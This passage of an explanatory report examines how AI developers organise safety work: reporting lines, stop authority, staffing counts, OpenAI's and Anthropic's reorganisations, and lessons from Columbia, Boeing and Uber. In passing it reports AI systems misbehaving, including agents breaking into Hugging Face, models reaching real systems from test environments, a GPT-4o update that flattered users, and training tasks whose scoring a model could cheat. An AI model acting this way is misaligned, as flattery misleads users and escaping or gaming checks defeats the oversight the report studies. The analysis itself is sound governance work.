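Schuett looked for good studies of whether the arrangement reduces harm and found none. The closest evidence, which covers only internal audit, is a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but their perceptions are weak evidence that accidents fell. The better argument for the three lines is that they force a company to write down who owns each risk, which makes it easy to spot risks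 that have no owner.

In 2022 neither the big technology companies nor the AI labs appeared to use the model, although the big companies did have internal auditors. The EU's Code of Practice now calls for its signatories to divide responsibility in a similar way.

### How Anthropic divides responsibility

Anthropic gives much of the responsibility to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has included the post since its first version in 2023. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release a model, reviews major contracts, and oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources. The officer also receives reports of possible violations and decides what the policy means where it is unclear.

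In Schuett's terms, the officer's post combines two lines of defence, because the officer both approves decisions and monitors whether the company's decisions follow the policy. As a check, Anthropic lets staff report violations to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer go to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside reviewer also examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe.

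Anthropic's (2026) review of its first year under the policy shows the limits of a procedural review. Anthropic found that one round of evaluations had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The weak tests are the more serious problem, since they can make a dangerous model look harmless. A procedural reviewer can catch a missed deadline, but it takes an evaluator to notice a weak test.

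Anthropic also has three internal channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a forum for general concerns, and an anonymous route for violations of the policy. It promises confidentiality to staff who use them. OpenAI's May finding, an agent with an improvised message board, was odd but not obviously an emergency or violation. At Anthropic, a report like that would probably go to the general forum, where it would help only if somebody had the time and knowledge to recognise it.

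The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are above the officer. The trust elects directors and has no financial stake in the company. It can ask for an outside review of a *Risk Report*, Anthropic's regular assessment of the dangers of its models, and must approve the choice of reviewer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, examines the prospectus that Anthropic published before its share sale. The founders together hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and he concludes that they and the employees can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

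Rank-and-file staff are another check, since they can read a Risk Report and object to it. Until July, Anthropic promised to show the unredacted final reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises this to at least 200 employees, about 4 percent of the roughly 5,300 it had in September, while the others see a lightly redacted version. It says it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown. Both reasons are sensible, but fewer people can now spot a mistake in the redacted parts.

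In its prospectus, which The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* dates to 26 October 2026, Anthropic is more open about pressure than about staffing. It tells investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. It also concedes that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, found no figure for safety spending in the draft they reviewed, only a statement that the company must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the officer has secured the "sufficient resources" that the policy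 requires.

### A temporary reassignment

Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and in April 2026 it led an effort that took priority over other work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort began before the summer's incidents, although Anthropic didn't disclose it until 31 August.

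A surge like this gets a lot done quickly and uses people who know where the product is weak, but its leaders can only send people to weaknesses they have thought of. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. In several of these, Claude models reached real computer systems because somebody had left internet access open by mistake. The Office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, notes in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An auditor who asked for a list of every place where unreleased models run might have found the gap sooner, because that list should include outside firms' computers even if no team at Anthropic looks after them.

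That same April, Anthropic froze changes to its *training environments*, the automatically scored practice tasks on which a model learns. Its staff had been producing them faster than reviewers could check them. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, central teams rebuilt the checks while the people who had built each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. A central group decided which environments could return to training, so the arrangement resembles a hub. It still depended on people taking the warnings seriously, and in some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

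### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind gives committees a larger role. In April 2025 it described two of them. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends measures against the risks of much more capable systems. Staff in the model groups still have to find time to carry out the recommendations.

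Microsoft is closer to the hub model. Its Office of Responsible AI sets rules for the whole company, and staff in engineering, research and sales apply them alongside their other duties. Microsoft also has an AI ethics advisory body, the Aether Committee. Schuett suggests that a board of this type could do some of the third line's work if it were independent of management.

Meta has moved from a central team towards embedded specialists. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and transferred most of the members to the group that builds generative AI. This made them more likely to attend the first meeting about a new feature, but they no longer had a manager whose only concern was safety. Schuett gives Meta's Oversight Board as another example of an ethics board. It is independent of management, but it rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram and doesn't approve models.

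xAI, which SpaceX now owns, planned in its risk framework of August 2025 to give major risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a named owner. That is a good start, but an owner needs people to run the tests, and xAI seems to have very few.

### Counting safety staff

In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made the best-known attempt to count AI safety staff, and called her figures a rough estimate. *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column on the anonymous website Mentat, gives the figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. OpenAI accounted for around 200 of the safety staff and xAI for two or three.

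Mentat objects that the count doesn't define what it measures, and the definition can change the answer a great deal. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in May 2023 that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, but only 129 did so full-time. Either figure could be correct, depending on whether the count includes people who split their time with other work. A count of people who publish alignment research would leave out engineers who protect model weights from theft and moderators who read reports about self-harm.

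The size of a safety team also depends on when it is counted. In the spring, Anthropic temporarily moved 150 engineers to security and privacy work, a number equal to 40 percent of Olson's total for all four companies. Anyone who counted that work as safety would have found a much larger safety staff at Anthropic in May than in August.

The percentage of employees who work on safety also depends on the size of the rest of the company. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall from 4.4 to 2.5 percent. Job advertisements are no better as a measure of safety staffing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, points out that they show which roles a company wants to fill, and that a team with 20 vacancies could be large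 and growing or brand new.

Computing power gives another measure. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic said about 6 percent of the computing it used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Job titles don't affect this figure, but Anthropic had to decide which experiments counted as safety, and one week may not be typical. The figure also leaves out work that needs little computing, such as persuading a product lead to drop a feature.

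A more useful disclosure would give the number of people in each kind of safety work, how many do it full-time, whom they report to, and the date of the count. Until companies publish that, small differences in their reported headcounts mean very little, though large ones are still informative. Two or three people can't cover six kinds of safety work, so at xAI either other staff do most of it under different titles or much of it doesn't get done.

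### A company of thirty people

A thirty-person firm that sells a tutoring app built on another company's model needs very little of this structure. The model's developer does the alignment research and tests for dangerous capabilities, neither of which the firm could repeat itself. The firm still has to protect its pupils, prevent misuse of the app and secure its own records. One person can coordinate this work part-time.

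The person responsible for safety might be the engineer who already runs the testing, with two days a week set aside for safety work. On those days she should report to the chief executive, because the head of product is the person most likely to want her back on product work. For the same reason, the money for her safety work should come from the general budget. The head of product is still responsible for the app's risks and has to fix the problems she finds.

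Her main tools could be a short hazard analysis, an incident log and a set of 200 test conversations, in which simulated pupils ask for finished homework, try to get the tutor to act as their girlfriend or mention cutting themselves. She runs the set before each release, and also every week because the developer may change the underlying model without the firm noticing. She also asks for a contract term that requires the developer to give advance notice of such changes.

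The firm needs outside help. A child-protection specialist could work for it one day a month and take calls about serious cases. Once a year, someone with no stake in the app could read the incident log and a sample of the test results, and report to a non-executive director. That gives the firm its three lines of defence, with the head of product as owner, the engineer as overseer and the outside reviewer as auditor.

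The rule for switching off the app's open-ended chat should be short enough to fit on a card. Four engineers take turns on call, and the one on duty may switch it off at any hour without asking anyone. Both the safety engineer and the chief executive must agree before the firm switches it back on.

Suppose the weekly test shows on a Tuesday night that the tutor has stopped directing distressed pupils to a counsellor and now discusses their troubles at length. The engineer on call switches off the chat but leaves the fractions exercises running. On Wednesday the safety engineer finds that the model changed over the weekend. She rings the specialist, and they rewrite the app's instructions and add a dozen test conversations before the chat returns on Friday.

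Her two days a week and the specialist's visits take up about 1.5 percent of the firm's working time, less than half the share that Olson estimated for the frontier developers. That may well be enough for a maths tutor, but it wouldn't be for another firm of thirty that sells a companion chatbot to lonely people, because the attachment its customers pay for could also harm them. That firm should probably hire a clinician before a second salesman.

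## Should safety teams be separate from the teams they check?

The tutoring firm's engineer reports to the chief executive instead of the head of product on the days she works on safety. Large AI companies haven't all chosen this kind of separation. In July 2026, OpenAI moved its safety teams under a vice president who is also responsible for research, and its reasons are worth considering.

### The two arguments

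People who want safety staff inside the development groups reason roughly like this:

1. Developers settle a model's most important features early, when they choose its data and decide which behaviour to reward.
2. Only people who take part in those decisions can change them.
3. So safety staff must work alongside the developers.

People who want them outside start from a different worry:

1. People judge badly when the managers who control their pay and promotion want a particular answer.
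2. Even a good judgment changes nothing if the manager with the launch date can ignore it.
3. So the people who check a model need another reporting line and stop authority, the recognised power to delay or halt training or a release.

The conclusions are compatible in principle, since one is about where people work and the other is about whom they report to. An engineer can work with the training group every day while a manager outside it sets her salary. They conflict in practice because the manager who assigns a person's daily work usually ends up assessing it too.

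The claim about early decisions holds for data and scoring. It holds less well for an app's instructions, and it doesn't hold for the decision to release, which has to come last.

People outside a team can change its designs by writing rules that designers follow. The committee behind ISO 12100 does this for presses its members will never see. But a rule helps only if its author knows in advance what to require. If a researcher suggests that the model could learn from customers' ratings, and the experiment is running two days later, nobody outside the group knows that a rule might be needed. Including safety staff in the team is therefore most valuable for hazards that nobody has foreseen.

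There is good experimental evidence that conflicts of interest distort judgment, though it comes from pollution audits rather than AI development. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants there. For about half of them, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the readings. Under the old arrangement, suspiciously many readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

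The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered by itself. The auditors also worked for outside firms rather than for the factories. Still, if a conflict of interest can distort a gauge reading, it can presumably distort an evaluator's judgment of whether a model's strange answer is serious.

The argument for separation applies only to checking. Much of a safety team's work is building, and the people who do it need to work alongside those who train the models.

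### What OpenAI has tried

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work so often that it offers something close to a series of trials, though nobody designed them as such.

In July 2023 OpenAI created a *Superalignment* team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, and OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’* quotes Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get the chips it needed. The case suggests that a separate team is not enough if other people control the computers,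 even when the team has its own leaders, a co-founder's backing and a public pledge.

Departures continued that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher and critic who had quit in April, estimated in an interview with Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks, remained. He thought his colleagues were "individually giving up" rather than acting together.

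OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, a smaller group led by Miles Brundage, advised on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. OpenAI broke up the team in October 2024, when Brundage left to write more freely, and moved its members to other teams. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* notes that people who left OpenAI's safety teams in this period often mentioned changes in its culture and too little investment in safety.

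OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, then became "chief futurist", and he resigned in July. The team's main job was to explain the company's mission to staff and the public, though Gizmodo treats it as a successor to Superalignment. Neither Mission Alignment nor AGI Readiness checked models before release, so critics overstate their case when they count each closure as a lost safeguard, although each time OpenAI did lose a manager whose job was to keep asking one uncomfortable question.

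OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization affected people who check models. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, who had led alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo that Wired obtained. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after much shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

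Chen's point about speed strengthens this argument for integration. A separate team that needs three weeks to examine a model is of little use if the company releases one every four weeks. But shorter cycles put more pressure on whoever has to say that a model isn't ready, and that person now answers to an executive with research to deliver. Chen promised a role in launch decisions but did not mention the power to block a launch. Glaese presumably can't also be the executive who monitors large-scale risks under the EU's Code of Practice, because the Code bars that executive from running research.

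When OpenAI folded safety into research, it was putting safety under a research lead for the second time in less than two years (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The company may have returned to this arrangement because it found that it works or because it found the alternatives too inconvenient, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

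Preparedness is OpenAI's name for its work on whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for instance through biological weapons or hacking. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and had made senior staff in existing teams responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity.

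An OpenAI spokesperson told ETV Bharat and other outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputes the division by subject.

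The disagreement may therefore be partly about whether several leaders under one head count as a team. The practical worry is dangers that cross subjects, such as a model that hacks into a laboratory to get its unpublished work on viruses. Constantin concluded that no single team now had a view of all the risks together. By OpenAI's account Jain does, but she also runs the rest of the safety organisation and reports to Glaese.

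This reshuffling cannot explain the Hugging Face attack, because staff missed the warning signs in May and early July under the older structure, when safety still had its own head. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed first. OpenAI answered that every major AI lab has met the same problem, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the attorney general's allegation, but if it is right, changing who safety teams report to would address only part of the cause.

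### Who can say no

OpenAI also has formal bodies for decisions about risk. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, evidence on catastrophic risks goes to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff appointed by management. The group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can look into those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

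The committee gained power in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business and needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the terms they reached, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. It also has a separate reporting line, since its chair may not sit on the board of the commercial company. The chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press that autumn whether the committee had ever held up a release.

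Directors can act only on what reaches them, so it helps if they know what to ask for. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the non-profit's board and its safety committee. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, quotes his view that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the danger of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with his background can see what is missing from a test report. The advisory group below him lost experience when Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired it, left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists her departure among several from the safety teams.

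### The flattering update of April 2025

A framework for catastrophes doesn't cover a chatbot that is merely too agreeable. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it within days. The new version praised users' bad ideas, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week after the release, the company published a frank review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

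The flattery came from changes in training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and many users give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. Combined with other changes, the new reward weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good. In its *A/B tests*, a small share of customers got the new version while the rest kept the old one, and those with the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly describing a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but nobody named it as the problem, and no test before release measured it.

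OpenAI thus gave the approval of many users more weight than the unease of a few testers. In the review it called this "the wrong call". Over the weekend it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the old version.

This case can support either embedded or separate safety teams. Someone working alongside the post-training group when it added the ratings could have asked what people reward with a thumbs-up, and a test for flattery would have taken little effort at that point. But the testers noticed something, and their managers overruled them based on the kind of numbers a company also uses to measure growth.

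Separation alone would probably not have saved the launch, because an independent tester with the same vague feeling would have had little evidence to support it. The testers needed a rule that an unexplained worry from experienced people delays the release until somebody has investigated it.

OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when the figures look good. It would also explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. These changes added reasons to block a launch, but the review did not name anyone outside the existing chain of managers who could block one.

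### Three dismissals

A company that controls a checker's pay and promotion can also dismiss them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company and the researchers give very different reasons for the dismissals.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In early September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model Astra used a design that revealed less of its reasoning. While looking for the site's source, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher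 who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

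Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's oversight bodies, adds that the article damaged their own effort to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, when OpenAI was still writing its policies for such contacts. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed the company's secrets from it first. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She replies that she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the company to end it, and had reported within minutes the one sensitive message she opened by mistake. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters.

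OpenAI has published no evidence, so outsiders can't say who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a rule about which channels to use while doing what his job requires. The company has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and its chief scientist feared that publicity would start a race to build models nobody can monitor. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, which makes it hard for their former colleagues to know what to avoid. Korbak says some are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over a document he called harmless.

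The Hugging Face investigation illustrates a problem with merging safety and research. Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would get too little access. Both concerns were reasonable, but one executive was responsible for both, so the company settled the conflict without anyone at her level whose job was to argue for outside scrutiny.

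### Columbia, Boeing and Uber

Older industries have had more time to try these arrangements, and investigators have documented what went wrong. Their reports are weak as evidence because they describe organisations that had an accident and contain little about similar ones that didn't.

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing soon after launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally demanded proof of safety. The same programme managers were responsible for cost, schedule and safety, and their budget paid for much of the safety staff.

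The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical requirements, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly.

The power to define an anomaly carries over to AI very well. In May, OpenAI's staff needed somebody with the authority to call the agent's message board an anomaly. Control over exceptions carries over less well because it depends on precise requirements. The shuttle's specifications said that debris should not strike it, but an AI company has few rules that clear. Relying on a separate office is also risky. NASA set one up after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, yet safety staff hardly spoke at the meetings about the foam.

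Boeing changed its reporting lines after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Most of its engineers had answered first to business managers. In September 2019 the company decided that they would answer to the chief engineer, who would report to the chief executive. It also created a central safety organisation and a board committee to oversee safety.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out four bolts after a repair at the factory. The new reporting lines had dealt with pressure on designers, but this fault arose in production. A month later, experts convened by the Federal Aviation Administration reported on the Boeing employees who approve work on the regulator's behalf. The experts found that the reorganisation had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with these employees, but that managers could still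 retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. This may be the most useful finding for AI companies, because a separate reporting line protects an evaluator only if the people in it also decide her salary.

The closest technical parallel is Uber's self-driving car programme. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator was looking at her phone. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one and disabled the carmaker's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

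The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the operator's distraction, but traced several contributing failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The test division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. As in the Hugging Face attack, a test of an unfinished learning system harmed outsiders who had never agreed to take part. The case strongly supports employing people whose main job is safety. It doesn't show whom they should report to, because Uber's test division had no such people.

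### What safety staff tell interviewers

Two studies describe the work from the point of view of people who do it. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on *responsible AI*, a term that covers fairness, transparency and related aims. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into products at technology companies.

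Rakova's interviewees described companies that mostly reacted to outside pressure, such as bad press. Many did safety work on top of another role, and it didn't count towards the measures that decided their careers. Nobody was clearly accountable for the result. The interviewees wanted management to build safety work into ordinary processes, with its own measures and rewards. That favours integration, provided the developers' own bonuses also depend on safety.

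Ali and colleagues found three obstacles. Companies put product launches before everything else. They rewarded what they could measure, and ethical harm is hard to measure, which is also why usage figures outweighed the testers' unease about GPT-4o. Frequent reorganisations destroyed the relationships the work depended on. A person without authority gets things done because a particular engineer trusts her, and after a reorganisation she has to build that trust with someone new. These obstacles made it personally risky to raise a problem, especially for people from marginalised groups.

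The finding about reorganisations gives both sides reason for caution, because any new structure, however well designed, begins by breaking up old contacts. In August, the OpenAI teams that work on aligning the most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization", according to a Wired report cited by Axios, just when the company needed them to explain what its agents had done.

Interview samples of 25 and 26 people can show how a problem arises but not how common it is, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. Most of the interviewees dealt with biased or intrusive products rather than catastrophic risks. An evaluator who can show that a model writes working attack code may find it easier to get her managers to listen, because she can give them a number.

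### Working in the room, answering to somebody else

The evidence favours a mixed design for large developers. The people who build safety into a model should belong to the training and product groups. The people who check the model's safety should work within those groups too, but a separate safety department should pay and promote them, and only that department should be able to dismiss them. If a checker and the group can't resolve an objection, it should go to an executive who runs neither research nor product, and then to the board.

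Suppose OpenAI had worked like this in April 2025. A specialist hears in the planning meeting that the group wants to train on thumbs-up ratings, and she asks for a test for flattery. If nobody builds one, she can still use the testers' remarks a few weeks later to support a written objection. The launch then waits two days, about as long as the flattering version actually stayed in use, while somebody runs a few hundred long conversations. If the executive overrules her, the board's committee gets a copy of the objection.

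The time limit matters because the power to stop work has drawbacks. Most unexplained worries will turn out to be nothing, and if a checker stops a launch every week, people will soon avoid telling her about the next one. A false alarm causes little delay if the hold she can impose alone is short and lapses unless someone above her extends it. But for a release of weights, which nobody can take back, or a training run in which agents have started to probe the computers around them, the hold should last until the people responsible have answered the objection.

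Paying an embedded checker separately doesn't make her independent of the group she works with, because she will come to like her colleagues and share their deadline. Companies can move checkers to another group every year or two, though they lose some of the knowledge those checkers have built up. Or they can have a second checker who doesn't know the group repeat a sample of the work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The group may also stop inviting the checker to meetings. Its manager will be more careful to include her if his own assessment depends partly on whether she heard about decisions in time.

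Whoever creates a safety department can also deprive it of resources or close it, which is the problem that ended Superalignment. International banking guidance offers a partial remedy. Under the Basel Committee's 2015 principles, the board or its risk committee should approve the dismissal of a bank's chief risk officer, and the bank should disclose it publicly. Under European privacy law, a company's data protection officer reports to the highest level of management, which may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. An AI company could adopt both rules now and also require board approval for any cut in the safety department's computing power. But a board as eager to launch as the managers could still approve the dismissal and the cuts.

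Outside assessors give a checker who has been overruled someone else to raise the concern with. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside. The protocols cover conversations with employees, disputes and the publication of results. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can talk to the engineers responsible, and can see source code, training data and monitoring systems where an evaluation requires it. Wang fears that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". OpenAI could make staff less afraid by giving every employee a written list of what they may tell an assessor and through which channels. The board's safety committee could also review any dismissal that involves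 such a conversation before the dismissal takes effect.

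## Which fields of expertise a safety team needs

A company has to decide what its safety staff need to know, as well as where they work and whom they answer to. An overseer whose pay doesn't depend on the launch can still miss a hazard she doesn't understand. For example, some experienced testers thought the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, but none of them identified the problem as flattery.

### From hazards to people

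A company does better to choose its fields of expertise from its hazard analysis. For each hazard, the team lists the judgements that somebody will have to make, then asks who is competent to make them. If the company instead hired one person from each of several respectable fields, it would have a philosopher and a lawyer whether or not its product needed them, and might still have nobody who can tell a working recipe for a nerve agent from a plausible but wrong one.

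If an assistant strengthens a sleepless man's belief that his neighbours are sending him messages through the radio, the safety team has to make four judgements, and hardly anyone can make all of them. A psychiatrist can judge whether the belief looks like illness or just an odd opinion, and whether a particular reply makes it worse. A machine-learning engineer can work out which part of the training produced the bad replies, and a person who designs experiments can tell whether a fix reduced them by more than chance would explain.

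The company also needs to check a candidate's competence, because people who have read a lot about psychosis can be very confident about it without being competent. It can test her by mixing cases with known answers into her work. For questions without known answers, it has to rely on her training and on her experience of the consequences, such as having seen patients get worse after a well-meant remark.

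Microsoft's AI red team generally starts with the harm that could follow in the real world and works back to the attacks that could cause it, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to do this too. The same model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patients' records in another, and only the second product clearly needs a doctor to test it. Starting from the harm can also reduce the expertise a team needs, since a small model with little knowledge of chemical weapons may not need a weapons chemist to examine it.

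### Five tasks

Most of the judgements belong to one of five tasks:

- *Describing the threat* means working out who could be hurt, how, and what an attacker would still need to do after the model had answered.
- *Writing tests* means turning that description into prompts, simulated users or practice tasks that a model can pass or fail.
- *Judging outputs* means reading what the model produced and deciding whether it is dangerous, harmless or merely wrong.
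- *Designing the remedy* means changing the data, the training, the tools or the safeguards.
- *Deciding what risk is acceptable* means choosing how much of the hazard may remain, and for whose benefit.

Skill at one task doesn't carry over to the next. A toxicologist can see that a synthesis would fail at the third step, but may not know how to write 500 prompts that cover the subject evenly. An engineer can write the prompts in an afternoon, but may misjudge the answers. If she takes nonsense for a working recipe, the company will think its model more dangerous than it is. It is worse if she dismisses a working recipe as nonsense, because the company will then underestimate the danger.

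Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams, which have the staff and money to address them, make the fixes. Testers therefore don't have to evaluate their own fixes, but each fix depends on how well a product team understands a problem that someone else found.

The last of the five tasks differs from the others because it requires a judgment that testing can't settle. Suppose a weapons filter has two settings, and the higher one stops 98 of every 100 dangerous requests instead of 95 but wrongly blocks 40 of every 10,000 students instead of 4. An engineer can measure these rates, and a weapons expert can explain how bad the three additional requests might be. But two people who agree on every figure can still choose different settings, without either making a mistake the other could point out, because they disagree about how much inconvenience to students is worth accepting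 for a small reduction in a terrible risk.

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, made a similar distinction at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). She said that people define and measure risk, while safety is a social construct, a level of risk that people have agreed to accept. Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society added that power can determine how much risk counts as acceptable and who has to bear it. In the filter example, the developer earns money from the students the filter doesn't block, while strangers bear most of the risk from the requests it misses.

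In an AI company, a named executive who answers to the board should decide what risk to accept, after hearing from people likely to be harmed. The experts' job is to make sure the executive understands that risk. Experts do set limits on radiation doses and bridge loads, but usually under a government mandate and with public reasons that others can challenge.

An engineer who sets a filter's threshold at 0.7 because the curve looked good there has decided how much risk is acceptable, perhaps without realising it. The person responsible for that decision often never hears of it. Safety teams should treat every pass mark and threshold as a decision about acceptable risk, and record who made it.

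### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's nuclear classifier is a good example of dividing these tasks between organisations, because neither partner could have done them all. The classifier is a program that labels conversations about nuclear technology as concerning or harmless. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, and the department's laboratories.

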